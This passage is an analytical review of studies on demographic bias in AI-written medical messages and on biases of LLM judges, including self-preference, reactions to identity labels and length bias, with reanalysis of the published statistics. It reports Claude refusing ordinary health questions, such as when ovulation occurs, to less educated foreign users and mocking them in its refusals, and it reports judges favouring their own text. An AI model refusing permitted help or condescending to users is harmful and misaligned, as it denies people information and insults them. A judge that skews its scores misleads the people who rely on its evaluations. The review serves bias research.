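Claude's accuracy fell slightly for the less educated American and by about 25 points for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and Llama 3 did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. The results show that Claude did very badly for people who were both foreign and less educated, but they don't support a general rule that models answer less educated people worse.

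Refusals followed a similar pattern. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% of questions with no biography. A February 2026 MIT News article on the study reports that the models refuse more often for users with less education, weaker English or a non-US background. The refusal figures support this only for Claude, and only for users who were both less educated and foreign.

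Claude avoided some health topics, including anatomy and female health, with less educated users from Iran or Russia. In one example, it declined to tell such a user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for everyone else.

The study's researchers read the models' refusals to answer and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

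Claude may have used some of this language because it mistook the biography for a character to play. The prompt gave the biography and the question with nothing to connect them, and in several examples Claude answered as if it were the user, talking about "my village" or its own poor schooling. In other examples, it clearly addressed the user in an imitation of his broken English, which is hard to see as anything but mockery. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect.

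Condescension is a problem for studies of empathy because it can sound warm. For example, a rubric that rewards comfort might give some credit to this invented reply: "Don't worry about the medical words, my friend. Just take your tablets and leave the thinking to us." The patient would learn nothing from it and might feel insulted. Some of the speeches behind the higher affective scores for less educated patients in the ETH Zurich study could therefore have been condescending. This is only a possibility, because Yao and colleagues didn't score condescension, but anyone could check the speeches they released.

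### Judgements about patients' understanding and pain

A model may also assess patients differently without this appearing in its messages to them. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on eight clinical cases. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance in all 32 combinations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated their agreement with 22 statements about the patients, including whether the patient understood the situation and needed pain treatment.

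Ratings of patients' understanding differed by education in two cases, by 0.14 and 0.24 points. The direction is unclear, because less educated patients scored lower according to the paper's text, but the order of its printed averages suggests the opposite. Ratings for pain treatment were slightly higher for men than for women (4.25 against 4.12 in one case and 3.24 against 3.07 in another). Ratings differed significantly by the patient's sex on seven of the 22 statements and by education on three.

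These gaps are small, but with more than 50,000 ratings even small gaps can be statistically significant. Education had a much larger effect in the part of the study on diagnosis. For a patient having a panic attack, the models put the correct diagnosis among their top three in 53.3% of answers when the patient had only primary schooling and in 31.8% when the patient had been to university. Nearly all of that difference could come from Qwen, whose figures were 98.3% and 30.8%.

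Liu and colleagues measured models' judgements about patients, not the tone of their replies. A model that rates a patient's understanding as low might explain things more patiently or talk down to him. The results show that models can use education and sex when assessing a patient, but not that the patient would receive a colder message.

### Gender in the ETH Zurich speeches

Yao and colleagues found no significant gender difference in either kind of empathy in any pair. The table shows the gaps in affective empathy. Positive numbers mean that speeches to female patients were warmer.

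| Text and rater | Gap, female minus male | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's text, rated by GPT | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Claude's text, rated by Claude | 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.21 |
| GPT's text, rated by GPT | 0.00 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| GPT's text, rated by Claude | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.18 |

(The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard deviations, with 78 speeches for each gender.)

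The paper gives the gap in the second row as 0.04 in one table and 0.09 in another, for the same speeches and the same rater. A breakdown by gender in a third table fits 0.04. The first two tables also differ slightly on cognitive empathy in both pairs that Claude rated, while the figures for GPT's ratings match. Perhaps the researchers used two versions of Claude's ratings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The conclusion is the same either way, because even a gap of 0.09 isn't significant (p = 0.305).

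The largest gender gap was in cognitive empathy, where GPT rated Claude's speeches to female patients 0.10 higher than those to male patients. The p-value was 0.087 before correction for multiple tests and 0.160 after, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

### What size of gender gap the study could detect

A power calculation gives the smallest true gap that a study of a certain size would usually detect:

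smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of speeches for each gender. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for 80% of such studies to pass it. Together they make 2.8. With 78 speeches for each gender and a standard deviation of about 0.5, the detectable gap is 2.8 × 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 78), or about 0.22 points. Yao and colleagues don't report this calculation. It also leaves out their correction for multiple tests, which would make the detectable gap somewhat larger.

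The study was therefore large enough to detect a gender gap as big as the education gap in Claude's text. It would probably have missed a gap of 0.1, equivalent to 10 in every 100 speeches scoring one level higher for women than for men.

Detecting a gap of 0.1 with the same power would take about 390 speeches for each gender, or five replies to every prompt. Comparing each speech with the one for an otherwise identical patient of the other gender would also help. In most pairs, removing the variation between diagnoses would lower the detectable gap from 0.22 to about 0.19.

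Other studies of the same generation of models don't fill this gap. Gabriel and colleagues found no significant difference by gender, but they probably compared fewer than 50 posts. *Dr. Bias* found similar reading levels for men and women but didn't measure empathy directly. Malik and colleagues report that stating a gender changed Llama 3 70B's EPITOME scores by −0.61 to 0.13, but that range covers four genders and three components of empathy, so it doesn't give the difference between women and men.

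### Gender in newer models

One newer study, *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), did find more empathy towards women. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 160 consultations each in English, Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 labelled every turn, counting a doctor's turn as empathetic if it explicitly acknowledged the patient's emotional state. In the Hindi and Telugu consultations, the share of empathetic turns was 12 percentage points higher with female patients, and doctors were 6 points less directive with them. The US English consultations differed in the same direction, but only by about 3 to 4 points.

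The extra empathy toward women could be a response to what they say rather than to their gender. Gemini wrote the patients' lines too, and in the Indian languages it made women seek reassurance more often than men (by 14 points) and sound less certain (by 10 points). In one pair of Hindi examples about similar fevers, the woman asks whether it is anything serious, and the doctor tells her not to worry. The man only reports his symptoms, and the doctor tells him to take his medicine and rest.

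The patients in the ETH Zurich experiment never speak, so this kind of difference could not arise there. To show whether gender matters on its own, researchers could give a male and a female patient the same lines and have the model write only the doctor's.

The pattern may also be a stereotype that the model adds. In real Telugu consultations, Shailya and colleagues found that gender differences were small or reversed, with men seeking more reassurance and doctors being more directive with women. The real doctors were openly empathetic in 3.3% of turns, compared with 41.2% in the Telugu consultations that Gemini wrote. The study doesn't report significance tests for the gender differences, so their exact size is uncertain.

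Softer wording about women can also leave out information. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) compared AI-written summaries of case notes. Google's Gemma described men directly, as in "he is disabled", and women more gently, as in "she requires assistance". It also put less emphasis on the physical and mental health of women than of men, which could affect women's care. Llama 3 showed no such difference. The summaries were written for care workers, but a gentler message to a patient could omit information in the same way.

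Newer models don't always show smaller gender differences. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that several models' wording followed gender stereotypes when the gender in the prompt changed. The gap was significantly larger in GPT-5's messages than in GPT-4.1's. The messages weren't about health, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's lack of a measurable gender gap may not carry over to its successors.

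## Separating real differences from the habits of the rater

The empathy gaps in the ETH Zurich experiment are differences in scores, which depend on the judge as well as the speech. GPT and Claude each scored all 312 speeches, which makes it possible to estimate how much each judge's habits affected the results. The two often gave high warmth scores to different speeches, and GPT gave higher affective scores overall. These differences between the judges would not necessarily create a false difference between patients, but one could appear if the patient's description influenced a judge's scores.

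### How far the two judges agreed

Yao and colleagues report the correlation between the two judges' scores for the same speeches. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one judge's score doesn't help predict the other's.

| Speeches | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT's | 0.28 | −0.01 |

(The paper also gives a figure of −0.032 and labels it poor agreement. That figure compares GPT's scores for Claude's speeches with Claude's scores for GPT's speeches, so the judges were reading different texts.)

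The correlation of −0.01 between the two judges is less alarming than it looks, because GPT gave its own speeches the maximum cognitive score about 87% of the time. With so little variation, the correlation depends on the few speeches that scored lower, and the judges gave their lower scores to different speeches.

The affective scores varied more, so their low correlations matter more. Suppose each score is the warmth that both judges perceive plus the judge's own error, and that the two judges' errors are unrelated and equally large. The correlation is then the share of the variation in each judge's scores that comes from the warmth they both perceive. That share would be 46% for Claude's speeches and 28% for GPT's.

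If the errors are random, they average out over many speeches, so they make a comparison between groups of patients less precise but don't bias it. To detect the same gap, a study would need about 2.2 times as many speeches as it would with an error-free judge when the correlation is 0.46, and 3.6 times as many when it is 0.28.

Two judges can therefore disagree about individual speeches and still agree about differences between patient groups. This happened with education in Claude's speeches, but not in GPT's, where the judges' scores were less closely correlated.

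An error that depends on the patient does not average out. If a judge takes off a fifth of a point whenever the patient is a doctor, scoring a thousand more speeches will only measure that deduction more precisely. The correlations don't show whether the ETH judges' errors were random or depended on the patient.

### Text, severity and the remainder

The average affective scores show why it is easy to mistake a difference between texts for a bias in the judge:

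| | Rated by GPT | Rated by Claude | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT's speeches | 2.679 | 2.340 | 2.51 |
| Claude's speeches | 2.346 | 2.083 | 2.21 |
| Average | 2.51 | 2.21 | |

GPT and Claude both gave GPT's speeches higher scores than Claude's, by 0.333 when GPT was the judge and by 0.257 when Claude was. Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT inflates its own scores and Claude deflates its own, but the simplest explanation is that GPT's speeches were warmer. In that case, Claude's low scores for its own text were mostly fair.

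It helps to treat each average as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the text + severity of the rater + remainder

The four averages are enough to separate these parts:

- **Text.** GPT's speeches scored higher by 0.333 with one judge and by 0.257 with the other, an average of about 0.30.
- **Severity.** GPT scored higher than Claude by 0.339 on GPT's speeches and by 0.263 on Claude's, which also averages about 0.30.
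- **Remainder.** The two judges' preferences for GPT's speeches differ by 0.333 − 0.257 = 0.076.

(This breakdown is calculated from the published averages and does not appear in the paper.)

Only the remainder can be evidence of self-preference. If neither judge scored its own text higher for being its own, both should find the same gap between the two sets of speeches, and the remainder would be close to zero. The remainder of 0.076 is the sum of what both judges add to the scores of their own text, or 0.038 each if they add the same amount. Two judges are too few to determine the actual split. GPT could be adding 0.176 to the scores of its own text while Claude subtracts 0.100 from the scores of its own.

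The paper's variances and correlations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.20 for the remainder, so the affective scores are consistent with either no self-preference or a moderate amount.

Cognitive empathy scores show a clearer sign of self-preference. GPT scored its own speeches 0.032 higher than Claude's, and Claude scored its own 0.109 higher than GPT's. Together these differences add up to 0.141, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.25. Yao and colleagues call the cognitive bias minimal because each difference is small, but self-preference would produce this pattern. The effect is still small, and the scores are clustered near the top of the scale.

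If one judge is consistently harsher than another, comparisons between patients are not distorted as long as the same judge scored every group. Self-preference would not distort them either if it added the same amount to every speech. But the affective remainder may not be constant, because it ranges from −0.28 for heart disease to 0.31 for pancreatic cancer. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.27 either way, so some of the spread is chance, but the judges may also have reacted differently to how each model writes about each disease.

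### How researchers measure self-preference

Comparing a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other text often gives a wrong measure of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. In the study, models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgements, each a choice between two answers. No model judged its own answers, so the study measured whether judges favoured answers from their own family.

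The researchers compared how well each model family's answers did with a judge from the same family and with the other judges. Having a judge from the same family gave a lift of 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, and an average of 6.7 points across all four families. A simpler measure, without the comparison to other judges, suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. Qwen's answers won often with every judge, while Yi's lost often.

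Comparing judges on the same text removes the effect of quality, but a lenient judge will still seem to favour itself. One solution is to subtract each judge's average severity, as in the breakdown above. Another is to use ranks, because a judge that is generous to everyone still has to put one reply first and another last. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, define the bias for one answer as:

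bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own writer places it second, the bias is 2 places.

Comparing ranks instead of scores can reverse the conclusion about whether a model favours its own answers. In this study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, which suggests that it underrates them. But it ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, because it was harsh overall but less harsh on its own answers. Raw scores can therefore mislead about whether a model underrates or overrates its own answers.

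### Whether judges favour their own text

Careful studies still differ on how common self-preference is. Ansari and colleagues found it in all eight models they tested as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations, it averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

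Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found almost no tendency for models to favour their own selections. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, rather than writing anything itself, and all ten then scored every selection from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score. But the difference was only 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers controlled for the judges' severity and the quality of the selections, and dropped two judges that put over 80% of their scores on two neighbouring points of the scale.

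With those two judges included, the difference was 0.18 and statistically significant. But the researchers also found no significant self-preference in an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary from judge to judge.

Both results could be right, because Chae and colleagues removed the models' own wording and Ansari and colleagues did not. Several findings suggest that wording is what judges respond to:

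- In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than a panel of two stronger models did. After another model had rewritten all the answers in one lively style, the excess fell to 7.2 points.
- Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. Answers from the judge's own family were more predictable, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%.
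- Ansari and colleagues found that telling the judges who had written each answer did not strengthen the bias. It fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

Some of the self-preference that earlier studies found in AI judges was probably uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge voted for its own answer although it was the worse one. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a different model. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, they attributed the original vote to uncertainty on a hard question rather than self-preference. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated.

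The results of Ansari and colleagues are probably the better guide for empathy, since a judge of empathy reads full replies and mostly judges their wording. Neither study scored empathy, though. The medical judges ranked answers on overall clinical quality, and the researchers had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' views. A judge may therefore have sometimes ranked its own answer higher because the other seven judges had underrated it.

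### When the judge reads about the patient

The ETH judges read the patient's description before scoring each speech, so their scores may partly reflect what they expected that patient to need.

Let S(r, p) be the score for reply r when the judge believes it is for patient p. The gap between two patients then has two parts:

S(r₁, p₁) − S(r₂, p₂) = [S(r₁, p₁) − S(r₂, p₁)] + [S(r₂, p₁) − S(r₂, p₂)]

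The experiment measured only the sum of the two brackets. The first bracket compares two replies for the same patient, so it measures a difference in the text. The second compares the same reply for two patients, so it measures how the judge reacts to the patient's description.

For example, suppose speeches to patients with a high school diploma score 2.6 and speeches to doctors score 2.1. If the doctors' speeches score 2.3 when the judge is told they are for the less educated patients, the text accounts for 0.3 of the gap and the judge's reaction to the patient's education accounts for 0.2. That reaction could also hide part of a real difference, because the judge might score a cool speech to a doctor leniently, as though doctors needed less comfort. If the same speeches score only 1.9 when the judge is told they are for the less educated patients, the texts really differ by 0.7.

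A rater can be right to score the same message differently for different patients. "Your angiogram shows stenosis" may be considerate to a cardiologist and frightening to anyone else. But a study that reports warmer messages to one group should test whether the messages themselves differ or only the standard raters apply to them.

There is good evidence that judges respond to labels of this kind. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers added an invented label after each text, such as "educated" for one author and "uneducated" for the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows how much more often judges chose a story when it had the favoured label.

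| Judge | Educated author | Old author | Male author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8 points | 8 points | −2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 points | 7 points | 1 point |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 points | 15 points | −2 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 points | 29 points | −6 points |

Education had by far the largest effect of the three, and gender had hardly any. GPT-4o, one of the ETH judges, was among the steadier models. Claude 3 Haiku's 65 points are weak evidence about the other ETH judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Haiku is an older and smaller model.

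The judges almost never mentioned these labels when they explained their choices. On the stories, none of the six cited the author's age, and GPT-4o cited education in 1.5% of its explanations. Yao and colleagues also had their judges write a one-sentence reason for each score, but those reasons would probably not reveal a reaction to the patient.

These labels described the author of the text, though, not the person it was for. A judge may prefer a text by an "educated" author because that author seems more credible. A patient's education affects what the text should contain, and it's not obvious whether that would raise or lower the score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It found that crediting an unchanged answer to a disliked group, such as extremists, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 0.94 on a ten-point scale. Both studies show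 that a judge can react to a label when the text stays the same, but we can't infer from them the size or direction of the reaction in the ETH Zurich experiment.

### Longer replies score higher

Judges also tend to favour longer replies. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this among twelve biases of model judges, along with self-preference and reactions to identity labels. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. In the simulated consultations, the rise was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

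Longer answers deserve some of this advantage, since they can contain more useful information. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of length more directly by adding a few explanatory or linking phrases without changing the meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's scores then rose by only 0.04 to 0.32 on a ten-point scale, depending on the type of question. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the additions were short, but it suggests that padding alone has a much smaller effect than the ranks imply.

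Length could distort a comparison between patients if the model wrote more to some of them. Yao and colleagues asked for a short speech without setting a word count, and their tests don't adjust for length. If speeches about Alzheimer's disease were longer than speeches about heart disease, some of the gap in affective scores could come from the rater favoring longer speeches.

Adjusting for length could remove a real difference in empathy, since some messages may be longer because they offer more comfort. If one patient gets four sentences of comfort and another gets two, the first message is both longer and warmer. It is safer to report the gap with and without the adjustment. Researchers could also ask for messages of about 100 words, so that more comfort leaves less room for information in every message.

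### Hiding or swapping the patient

The simplest way to stop a judge from reacting to the patient's description is to leave it out and show only the speech. How well this works depends on what the speech itself reveals:

| Attribute | What may reveal it | Can researchers hide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | A title such as "Mrs", or sex-specific anatomy | Usually, since the speech addresses the patient as "you" |
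| Education | Technical words and long sentences | Partly |
| Age | Phrases such as "at your age", or references to parents or school | Partly |
| Diagnosis | The name of the disease, its treatment and its outlook | No |

A message that tells a patient their diagnosis has to contain it. Deleting the word "Alzheimer's" would do little to hide the diagnosis from the rater if the next sentence mentions memory loss and says there is no cure.

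Hiding who the patient is also prevents a judge from telling whether the writer has understood the patient's situation, though the judge can still recognise comforting words. Blinding therefore works better for rating affective empathy than cognitive empathy.

Researchers could instead keep the speech fixed and change the patient's description. For education, the judge would score every speech to an adult in the ETH data three times, once with each level of education in the prompt. There are 288 such speeches, so each judge would need only 576 extra scores for each kind of empathy. If changing the label shifted a speech's score by more than rescoring it with the same label does, the judge's scores would depend on the patient's stated education. Comparing different speeches under the same label would then measure the difference in the text.

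This design works well for gender and education, as long as the speech doesn't contradict the new description. It works less well for age, because a speech that mentions school would make no sense for an 80-year-old, and a judge might mark it down for that. It doesn't work at all for diagnosis, because researchers can't show a judge the same speech as a message about heart disease and then as one about cancer. They can still compare how judges score speeches about different diseases.

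It also makes sense to hide who wrote the speech. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection "your own", judges scored it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they labelled it the work of another model, regardless of who had made it. But hiding the writer removes only the effect of the label. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, nearly all the self-preference remained when the names were hidden.

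### Using several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces errors that the judges don't share. If each pair of judges has a correlation of r, the average of k judges has a reliability of:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For GPT's speeches, the reliability rises from 0.28 with one judge (the value of r) to 0.44 with two and 0.66 with five, assuming that the additional judges would agree with each other as well as GPT and Claude did. Yao and colleagues kept the two judges' scores separate, which makes disagreements visible, and suggest combining judges in future work.

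The judges should come from different developers. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's mix of model families led it to pick a different winner than a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

A panel of judges can't correct an error that all its members make. Every judge in the table of author labels favoured educated authors, so their average would too. Model judges may also share a view of what good communication is. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of people from different demographic groups. The models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. If ratings of empathy follow the same pattern, a panel of models could agree that a speech is warm when many less educated patients would not.

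Telling the judge to rate from the perspective of someone in the patient's group doesn't reliably fix this. When Occhipinti and colleagues tested such instructions, the ratings tended to move closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. Asking real patients is more expensive, but there doesn't seem to be a good substitute.

### The human panel in the ETH Zurich study

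Yao and colleagues also had people score some of the speeches, but on too small a scale to answer the questions left open by the models' scores. Four members of the research team scored 40 of GPT's speeches, ten each for African women, African men, European women and European men. All the patients had the lowest level of education.

All four annotators scored the speeches to women, but only one scored those to African men, and only one other scored those to European men. The scores for speeches to men are hard to compare because the annotators differed in severity. Their average affective scores ranged from 2.10 to 2.75, a gap about twice that between GPT and Claude as raters. The annotator with the highest affective average also had the lowest cognitive average.

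In all four groups, GPT scored its own speeches significantly higher than the annotators did, while Claude's scores did not differ significantly from theirs. Yao and colleagues interpret this as GPT being overconfident about its own text. But the annotators read only GPT's speeches, so we can't tell from their scores whether GPT scores only its own speeches generously or all speeches. GPT also gave Claude's speeches higher affective scores than Claude did, so it more likely scores all speeches generously.

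The panel's most striking result is that the annotators found speeches to African women less affectively empathetic than speeches to European women (p = 0.029). This was one of six tests that compared the two groups:

| Rater | Affective empathy, p | Cognitive empathy, p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 0.029 | 0.135 |
| GPT | 0.138 | 0.343 |
| Claude | 0.075 | 0.356 |

With six tests, one p-value below 0.05 is not very surprising. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, well below the observed 0.029. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Yao and colleagues used for their main results, raises the p-value to 0.174. Even if only the two human tests counted, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.025, still slightly below 0.029.

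Speeches to African women scored lower in all six tests, including when GPT and Claude did the scoring. The models' differences were somewhat weaker and not significant. Yao and colleagues write that the models "failed to detect this discrepancy", but a nonsignificant difference is not the same as no difference. The six results are also not independent, since all the raters read the same 20 speeches. Those speeches may have differed by chance, because GPT wrote only one for each prompt.

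The annotators had also read the prompts, so they knew which patients were African and may have reacted to that description, just as a model judge could. Yao and colleagues raise the possibility that raters might feel African women are entitled to more empathy. A rater who expected more for these patients would score the same words lower.

A better test of the gap is possible with the existing data. Ten prompts for each group means one for each of the ten scenarios, so every speech to an African woman has a counterpart to a European woman of the same age, with the same diagnosis and outlook. The published p-value matches a test that treats the two sets of speeches as unrelated, which leaves the differences between diagnoses in the data as noise. A paired test would compare each speech only with its counterpart:

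variance of the difference = 2 × σ² × (1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores within each group, and ρ is the correlation between counterparts. Pairing removes more noise when that correlation is stronger. For the human result to pass the Bonferroni threshold, ρ would have to be about 0.5. That is possible, because diagnosis had a large effect on GPT's ratings of these speeches, though only a modest effect on Claude's. A more convincing study would have GPT write several speeches for each prompt and have people outside the research team score them without seeing where the patient comes from.

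## Whether a difference in warmth is unfair, and what changes it

Claude 3.7 wrote more warmly to a patient with a high school diploma than to a doctor with the same disease. This may have been considerate to the patient with the diploma or unfair to the doctor. We can't tell which from empathy scores without a standard for how warm messages to different patients should be.

### Three standards of fairness

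Let W be the warmth of a message, A the patient's group, N how much the patient needs comfort, and B how much good the message does them. E is an average, and the vertical bar means "among patients with". Three standards are then possible:

- Same warmth for everyone: E[W | A] is equal in every group.
- Same warmth for the same need: E[W | A, N] is equal in every group at each level of need.
- Equal benefit: E[B | A] is equal in every group.

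The standard based on need follows a common definition of equity in health care, equal care for people in equal need, which Verlinde, De Laender and colleagues (2012) give in *The social gradient in doctor-patient communication*. This standard can conflict with giving everyone the same warmth. Suppose messages average 2.8 for patients who badly need comfort and 2.0 for everyone else, whatever their age. If 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones badly need comfort, messages to older patients will average 2.48 and messages to younger ones 2.16. The model treats patients with equal need equally, but the averages for the two age groups still differ by 0.32.

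Equal benefit is the hardest standard to check, because a judge scores the message, not its effect on the patient. Asking patients whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem. In one study that Verlinde and colleagues review, doctors met fewer of less educated patients' expectations, but those patients were as satisfied as the others.

A better approach is to show the same behaviour to different groups. The web-based experiment *Ethnicity and clinical empathy in primary care consultations* found that Black, White, South Asian and East Asian adults in the UK perceived similar levels of empathy in the same clinician behaviours. Equal warmth may well benefit those groups equally. The participants were relatively highly educated, so the result can't be extended to differences in education.

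The table applies the three standards to the ETH Zurich results.

| Attribute | Same warmth for everyone | Same warmth for the same need | Equal benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | Not met | Possibly met, if worse news calls for more comfort | Unknown |
| Age | Unclear, because the pattern depends on the rater | Unclear, because age and diagnosis overlap | Unknown |
| Education | Not met by Claude 3.7, unclear for GPT-4o | Not met by Claude 3.7, unless education reduces the need for comfort | Unknown |
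| Gender | No gap found, though a small one is possible | No gap found, though a small one is possible | Unknown, and equal warmth may not be enough if women and men want different amounts |

### Three hard cases

Of the differences in the ETH Zurich study, the colder messages to physicians have the weakest justification. A 50-year-old physician who learns that she has pancreatic cancer has about a 13% chance of surviving five years, the same as any other patient of her age in the experiment. She needs less explanation, and a message in technical language may suit her. But it's hard to see why she would need less comfort, and she may need more, because she understands at once what the diagnosis means. A colder message to her fails the standard of equal warmth and probably the standard of equal need. It could meet the standard of equal benefit only if doctors gain as much from a colder message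 as other patients do from a warm one, which the study did not test.

The second case compares a 50-year-old with heart disease and an 85-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. A difference in warmth is easier to defend here because the prompt describes the first disease as manageable and the second as incurable. Still, the 50-year-old may be terrified, and the model can't detect that because the patient hasn't said anything.

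The level of warmth matters as well as the gap. Claude gave its own 36 speeches about heart disease an average score of 1.64, so at least 13 of them must have scored 1, the grade for "little or no emotional resonance". Even if Alzheimer's patients deserve more comfort, that doesn't justify giving heart patients almost none. Requiring a minimum level for everyone would catch this problem, while a limit on the gap could be met by making the Alzheimer's speeches colder.

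In the third case, a man and a woman receive the same test result. The ETH Zurich study found no significant difference between messages to men and women, as equal warmth and equal need both require. Equal benefit is less certain, because in a survey of 529 cancer outpatients, women placed more importance than men on reassurance and emotional support when hearing bad news. But a model that comforted women more because of this average would give too little comfort to men who want reassurance and too much to women who would rather have the facts.

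### For and against tailoring

The case for tailoring is that patients differ in what they want, and a message that ignores this will suit some of them badly. Physicians already adapt in this way. In a study of 140 recorded consultations, included in the review by Verlinde and colleagues, doctors explained the reasons for a prescription more often to patients with a university degree and offered more emotional support to patients with less education.

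But that shows only what doctors do. In the survey of cancer outpatients, more educated patients cared more about how the doctor delivered the news and about receiving additional information. This gives some support for giving educated patients more information, but not for giving them less comfort, since the survey did not link education to wanting less reassurance.

Tailoring warmth by group also relies on a weak clue when better ones are often available. A patient's message that says "I can't stop thinking about this" shows her need for comfort far more clearly than her age or schooling could. But not everyone gives such clues. In two studies that Verlinde and colleagues describe, more educated people expressed their feelings more openly, and doctors gave more reassurance to parents who expressed more distress. A model that comforts only patients who show distress could therefore favour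 the educated, even without being told anyone's education.

A reasonable default would be to offer every patient some comfort, match the difficulty of the language to the reader, and add warmth in response to what the patient says or how serious the news is. It would also help if clinics asked patients whether they prefer a brief factual message or a fuller one. This is a judgement about fairness that the experiments have not tested.

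### How human clinicians compare

Few studies have examined whether doctors' warmth varies with patients' education. Verlinde and colleagues found 20 relevant papers from 1965 to 2011 but report that only three studies examined affective behaviour, such as reassurance and showing concern. The results conflict. A meta-analysis found no link between patients' social class and doctors' social or emotional talk, a study of 405 cancer patients found more emotional talk with high-income patients, and the study of prescriptions found more emotional support for less educated patients. The reviewers conclude that patients from lower social classes receive less socio-emotional talk, but also say the research on affective behaviour is too limited to support conclusions.

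A more recent study, *Is Sociodemographic Status Associated with Empathic Communication and Decision Quality* (Bruno, Guirguis and colleagues, 2022), found a pattern closer to the one in Claude's speeches. It analysed 48 recorded diabetes appointments in the Toronto area. Coders who knew nothing about the patients' backgrounds scored clinicians' responses to patients' emotional openings from 0 (denial) to 6 (a shared feeling or experience). Contrary to what the researchers had expected, patients with a college qualification received responses averaging 0.69 points higher than patients with a bachelor's degree or more.

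The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.01 to 1.36, so the difference could be close to zero. The 48 appointments also involved only 30 patients, and the analysis treated appointments with the same patient as independent. Bruno and colleagues call the associations evidence of systemic bias, but they did not measure how much comfort each patient needed.

The systematic review *Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology* cites studies in which physicians explained more to women and spent more of the conversation on psychosocial matters with them. In the ETH Zurich results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 showed no measurable gap of this kind, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did when it wrote both sides of a consultation. The review also reports that younger patients tend to ask more questions. Because this finding is about patients' behaviour, it can't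 show whether models repeat or reverse any tendency of doctors to be warmer to older patients.

Comparing warmth across diagnoses is even harder. Verlinde and colleagues excluded studies of communication about particular diseases. Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, note that earlier studies of lung cancer patients and hospice caregivers found mostly direct statements of emotion, while patients writing to family doctors mostly described problems. People facing a grave illness may give clinicians more opportunities to offer comfort, so warmth could differ between diagnoses even if clinicians responded to every opportunity in the same way.

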